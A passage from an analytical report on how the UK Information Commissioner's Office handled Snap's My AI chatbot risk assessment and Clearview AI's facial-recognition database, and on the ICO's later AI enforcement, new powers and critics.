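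The ICO's approach also raises a legal difficulty, because Article 36 refers to what the DPIA "indicates". All four versions indicated a high remaining risk, but the ICO looked at what Snap had actually concluded. Although this is more lenient towards companies that make honest mistakes, it weakens the duty, because a company can avoid it by later disowning its own assessment.

Lawyers advising other companies have mostly accepted that the error was accidental. *The Data Protection Impact Assessment takes centre stage* (Morgan, Kowalski and Burke, 2024) called it a simple mistake and recommended checking risk ratings repeatedly. *ICO's Snap My AI decision has lessons for everyone undertaking DPIAs* (Boardman) suggested an automatic check on any DPIA that records a high remaining risk.

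### What changed for users

The clearest change was to the notice that users see when they first open My AI. It originally told them not to share confidential or sensitive information, but Snap moved this warning to a support page in about May 2023. The ICO objected that Snap had given no reason for the move, and that there was evidence of users sharing special category data. Snap restored the warning in a revised notice, which it released on iPhones on 18 December 2023 and on Android phones four days later. According to the fifth DPIA, the notice also tells teenagers to speak to an adult if they are unsure about an answer.

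Snap's *Expanding Our In-App Parental Tools* (2024), published on 11 January, announced that parents would be able to stop My AI from responding to their child. Previously, parents could see that their child was using it but could not turn it off. The announcement did not mention the ICO, so it is unclear how far the investigation prompted the change.

In July 2023, before the preliminary notice, Snap had already told the ICO that it was sending OpenAI an indication of whether a user's stated age was between 13 and 17. By the fifth DPIA, it was also taking account of the age it inferred. Snap also described controls to stop teenagers using My AI to do their homework for them, including having it refuse to write essays.

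### What the ICO left undecided

The ICO found that Snap had a compliant DPIA "as of 22 November 2023", almost nine months after My AI's launch. It did not decide whether the DPIA in place at launch was lawful. It called the early risk assessments "cursory", which suggests that they were inadequate, but it never made its provisional finding final. The law firm Anthony Collins' *Investigation into chatbot* therefore overstates the outcome when it says that the ICO "concluded" that Snap had broken Article 35 before launch.

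The ICO said it did not issue an order because Snap now complied, so there was nothing left to correct. This did not rule out punishment for the earlier period because, as Boardman pointed out, fines and reprimands apply to past conduct, and a later improvement does not remove the grounds for them. The maximum fine for failing to carry out a required DPIA is £8.7 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ICO did not discuss a fine in its decision.

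Snap relied on consent, its contract with users and its legitimate interests as lawful bases for using people's messages, and on further grounds for special category data. The ICO accepted that Snap's DPIA listed these grounds, as it should, but did not assess whether they were valid. It also did not decide whether Snap could keep conversations for the life of an account, or whether users expected their conversations to inform advertising.

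On 17 September 2026 the Cologne Regional Court barred Snap from using personal data from My AI conversations for advertising, upholding a claim by Germany's federation of consumer organisations (Hesse, *Landgericht Köln*, 2026). Snap needs users' explicit consent for this (Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, *Snapchat darf KI-Chatdaten nicht einfach für Werbung nutzen*, 2026). The court also barred pre-ticked consent boxes and default alcohol and gambling advertising topics for teenagers, and Snap faces up to €250,000 per breach (Rijo, *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach over My AI chats*, 2026). The judgment is not final and does not bind the ICO, but it shows that a DPIA can meet the ICO's standard while some of the processing it describes remains open to serious legal challenge.

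### How the ICO, Snap and lawyers read the outcome

Stephen Almond, the ICO official who signed the decision, called the investigation "a warning shot for industry" in the ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024). He said that companies must assess risks before bringing products to market and that the ICO would use all its powers, including fines. Snap said it was pleased that the ICO had accepted its safeguards. It conceded only that its assessment "could have been more clearly documented", according to Turner's *What's Happening With ICO's Investigation Into Snapchat's 'My AI'?* The trade publication Decision Marketing called the outcome a "let off" in its headline, *ICO steps up GenAI warning despite Snapchat let off*.

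Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Snapchat case a blueprint for regulator engagement on AI*, saw the case as a model of constructive engagement. He noted that Snap had changed the ICO's mind on some points, including which company was responsible. The ICO had provisionally treated both Snap and its UK subsidiary as controllers, but later accepted that Snap alone made the decisions. Dowden also warned that the outcome was not an "unequivocal 'all clear'" for My AI.

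His praise fits the later stages better than the start, when Snap launched the chatbot before meeting the ICO and then declined to share its DPIA. Morgan and her colleagues were more sceptical, describing the preliminary notice as a checklist for the fifth DPIA and the whole exercise as a "rather protracted and expensive" way to produce one. But the threat of an order to switch My AI off in the UK got the ICO a much fuller assessment within seven weeks.

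## What the two cases changed in practice

### How long the cases took

More than four and a half years after the ICO issued its notices to Clearview on 18 May 2022, no tribunal has ruled on whether the company broke data protection law. The ICO's investigation took about 22 months, so most of the delay has come since the notices. The First-tier Tribunal took nearly eleven months after its hearing to issue a decision, and the ICO then waited about fifteen more for permission to appeal. Together, these two waits account for almost half the time since the notices. The Upper Tribunal recorded that the First-tier Tribunal had apologised for the first.

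Treating jurisdiction as a preliminary point also lengthened the case. The parties have argued about it at three levels, and they must still argue about the breaches and the fine if the ICO wins. Deciding jurisdiction first would have saved time if Clearview had won quickly and for good. Meanwhile, Clearview's database has grown from over 20 billion images in October 2022 to more than 60 billion three years later, by the company's own count in The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025).

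The Snap case moved faster. The ICO issued its preliminary notice a little over seven months after My AI's launch to subscribers on 27 February 2023, and made its final decision nearly fifteen months after the launch. The chatbot was available in the UK throughout. Even a final enforcement notice might not have changed that immediately, because under the Data Protection Act a company that appeals normally need not comply until the appeal ends, unless the ICO declares the matter urgent. Snap could have tried to keep My AI running for years by appealing, though a public fight over children's safety would have had its own drawbacks.

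Appeals can also take years when a company has a UK base. The ICO fined TikTok £12.7 million in April 2023 for letting children under 13 use its platform. TikTok challenged the procedure the ICO had followed, lost in the First-tier Tribunal in July 2025 and appealed again. It lost that appeal in August 2026, more than three years after the fine (Harris-Davison, 2026, *TikTok loses court battle over £12.7m child privacy fine*).

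The outsourcing company Capita, by contrast, admitted liability for a data breach and agreed in October 2025 to pay a £14 million fine without appealing. The law firm Slaughter and May's *London calling* describes it as unsurprising that the ICO has turned to such settlements to avoid appeals as demanding as Clearview's. If that is the reason, the Clearview case has influenced enforcement mainly by making litigation less attractive to the ICO. But the ICO can settle only with a company that is willing to pay, and Clearview has never accepted that the law applies to it.

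### What Clearview has paid and deleted

There is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of the UK fine or deleted any data because of the UK order. It does not have to do either while its appeal continues. It does follow the ban on serving UK customers, but it had stopped serving them before the ICO's investigation began.

Fines elsewhere in Europe are much larger. Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined Clearview nearly €100 million in total. Greece fined it €20 million, more than twice the Greek regulator's previous record, according to IAPP's *Greek DPA imposes 20M euro fine on Clearview AI*. The Greek case began when the non-profit Homo Digitalis complained on behalf of a woman who said Clearview had not properly answered her request to see her data.

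Most of this money appears to be unpaid. Clearview "systematically ignored" the European fines, according to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*. But Digital Watch's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria over GDPR violations* says the company has refused to comply or pay "except in limited cases", so one of the four countries may have collected something.

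Fines against Clearview are hard to collect because the company has no European base and US courts have traditionally declined to enforce other countries' fines. The ICO would face the same problem even if it won every remaining stage of its case, so its fine could become final and still go unpaid.

The campaign group noyb, which Max Schrems founded, tried to get round this on 28 October 2025 by filing a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against both Clearview and its managers. The GDPR lets member states create criminal penalties for breaches, and Austria has done so for some. noyb said that executives could face prison and personal liability, particularly if they travelled to Europe. The complaint is a request for prosecutors to act, and they have announced no charges, although PPC Land's headline refers to "criminal charges".

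People in the United States also lack a settled remedy. In July 2026 a federal appeals court threw out a class settlement between Clearview and people who said it had misused their public photographs. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reported that the court objected because the deal gave the nationwide group comparatively "meager" benefits and nobody representing them had agreed to it. This settlement was separate from the one that led Clearview to block images from Illinois.

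### Whether Clearview could remove UK faces

Burt reported that Clearview argued at the October 2026 hearing that a deletion order could end its business. That argument makes most sense if the company must remove every UK resident. It could remove some with location filters like those it built for Illinois, but few of its images have location data. Clearview estimated the share at 2%, replacing the 10% its chief executive had given in 2020 without searching the database. If the 2% figure still holds, about 1.2 billion of the 60 billion images have location data.

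The location of a photograph also doesn't reliably show where the people in it live. A filter for photographs taken in the UK would catch an American tourist in London but miss a Leeds resident on holiday in Spain.

In principle, Clearview could do better by using its own software. It could take the faces in photographs that clearly come from the UK, search for them in the rest of the database and delete the close matches. This would find many pictures with no location data, perhaps including the one from Spain. It would also delete pictures of many tourists, miss residents who appear in no identifiably British photograph, and require a huge number of new face searches on the people the order is meant to protect. Bringing back the opt-out that Clearview once offered UK residents would be simpler, but it would help only people who have heard of the company.

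Clearview could probably remove many UK residents from its database without going out of business, but it could not remove all of them. If the First-tier Tribunal upholds the findings of breach, it could replace the regulator's order with one requiring filters and deletion on request. The company could survive that more easily, but many UK faces would remain in the database.

### The ICO's work on AI since

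In January 2025, eight months after the ICO's decision on My AI, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, referred a complaint about the chatbot to the Justice Department. The complaint alleged that My AI had created risks and harms for young users. A referral does not itself start a lawsuit, and Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman that month, opposed this referral.

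In June 2025, the ICO set out its wider plans in its AI and biometrics strategy, *Preventing harm, promoting trust*. The announcement, which the Painting and Decorating Association reposted as *Information Commissioner*, cited the Snap case as part of the ICO's record. It also cited an order that stopped Serco Leisure, a UK operator of leisure centres, from using biometric technology to monitor its staff. The ICO has therefore used its power to halt biometric processing by a company against which it could easily enforce an order.

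Much of the work under the strategy is advice and voluntary engagement. By March 2026 the ICO was talking to 11 major developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as My AI, and seeking assurances about how they limit harm. This goes further up the supply chain than the My AI case, in which the ICO examined Snap but not OpenAI. The ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026) does not name the developers or say what they have promised.

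The ICO has also audited the use of facial recognition by British police forces, which, unlike Clearview's foreign clients, are plainly subject to UK law. By March 2026 it had published summaries for South Wales and Gwent, Essex, and Leicestershire. The West Yorkshire audit was under way, and Greater Manchester's was due in April. In a survey accompanying the strategy, 54% of people were concerned that police use of the technology would infringe their privacy (ICO, *Information Commissioner*, 2025).

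The closest successor to the Snap case concerns Grok, the AI system made by Elon Musk's xAI. After reports that people were using Grok to make sexual images of others, including children, without their consent, the ICO said on 7 January 2026 that it had contacted the companies responsible. On 3 February the ICO (2026) opened formal investigations into xAI and X Internet Unlimited Company, part of the social network X. In the Snap case, the ICO took nearly four months from My AI's launch to open a formal investigation.

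The Grok investigations are also broader than the Snap case, which was mainly about the risk assessment. The ICO is examining whether the companies had a lawful basis for using people's data, how they designed the system and whether they built in safeguards against harmful images. Ten months after opening the investigations, the ICO has announced no findings.

Jess Asato, a Labour MP, sued xAI for invasion of privacy over fake bikini images of her, according to ABC News' *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026). *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July she asked the High Court to make the company build permanent safeguards into Grok. If she wins, the court could order changes to Grok before the regulator decides whether anyone broke the law.

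### New powers from the 2025 Act

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives the ICO more ways to find out how a system works. Most of the Act's remaining data protection provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026). Since then, the ICO has been able to require an organisation to commission a third-party report and require people to attend interviews, as Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions on new investigatory powers for Information Commissioner* explains.

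Both powers would have been useful in the Snap case. The ICO could have interviewed the staff who filled in the risk assessments instead of relying on an executive's written statement, and perhaps required an outside expert to test whether My AI's safeguards worked for a 15-year-old. The powers would have helped less with Clearview, which could dispute an interview notice on the same jurisdictional grounds as a fine, and neither power makes appeals faster.

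The Act also replaces the ICO with the Information Commission, which will be led by a board instead of a single commissioner. In July, Markson (2026) reported in *Ex-senior civil servant among seven new Information Commission NEDs* that the board had seven new non-executive members. The government has committed to requiring a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, but was still preparing the necessary regulations in March 2026.

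Ministers want the regulator to help the AI industry as well as police it. In January 2026 two ministers asked the ICO for a plan to enable "safe AI-powered innovation". The ICO (2026) replied in May that it would work on the code, guidance on AI agents and a new AI strategy. Clearer rules could prevent a repeat of Snap's inadequate early assessments, but they would not have settled whether Clearview had to follow them.

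### The argument over enforcement

The Snap case is the best evidence for the ICO's approach. The duty to assess risks before launch already applied to chatbots, so Parliament did not need to pass an AI law first. The ICO then needed only to threaten an order, and never had to go to court.

The ICO can point to similar results outside AI. In *Temporary Acting Accounting Officer's foreword*, its chief executive, Arnold (2026), says that its work on cookies, the small files websites use to track visitors, has brought 979 of the UK's 1,000 most visited websites into compliance. The ICO sent preliminary enforcement notices to 20 that had not passed its checks. This is persuasive evidence that a credible threat can change many companies' behaviour quickly. However, learning how a chatbot responds to teenagers takes extensive testing, whereas anyone can check a website's cookies from outside.

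Critics can answer that Snap was not fined for launching My AI with a risk assessment the ICO called "cursory". Another company could reasonably conclude that it can release a product first and complete the risk assessment when the regulator asks. After the Snap case, the ICO warned that it would use fines. Yet *Objective 1* (2026), a chapter of the ICO's annual report for 2025/26, describes seven data protection fines, worth about £32.3 million, and none for an AI product. Capita and the social network Reddit account for £28.5 million of that. The ICO issued two enforcement notices that year and none the year before, while reprimands fell from nine to seven.

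In November 2025 the campaign group Open Rights Group organised a letter from dozens of academics, lawyers and organisations, asking a parliamentary committee to investigate what they saw as a collapse in the ICO's enforcement. They were particularly angry that the ICO had not formally investigated the Ministry of Defence over a leak that exposed Afghans seeking refuge in Britain. The ICO says in its annual report that it oversaw the ministry's own investigation, in a difficult case involving a court injunction and highly classified information. It adds that its interventions work best and fastest when they give organisations certainty about the law and help them follow it. It has promised to publish more of the analysis behind this claim in 2026/27.

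Arnold defends the smaller number of cases as a "more focused" pipeline. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *The ICO at a turning point* partly agrees, but warns that the new Commission will also inherit a serious capacity problem because of the number of complaints. That makes long cases like Clearview's harder to pursue.

Arnold also wrote in July 2026 that the ICO's court work had "reaffirmed" that companies monitoring UK residents cannot escape UK data protection law. The Upper Tribunal had ruled this way, but Clearview's appeal was still pending. In *60 miliard tváří*, the Czech journalist Vlačihová calls Clearview a test of Europe's tools for enforcing data protection rights and says the test is not going well. Her description is more accurate than Arnold's, given the unpaid fines and a database that has tripled in size.
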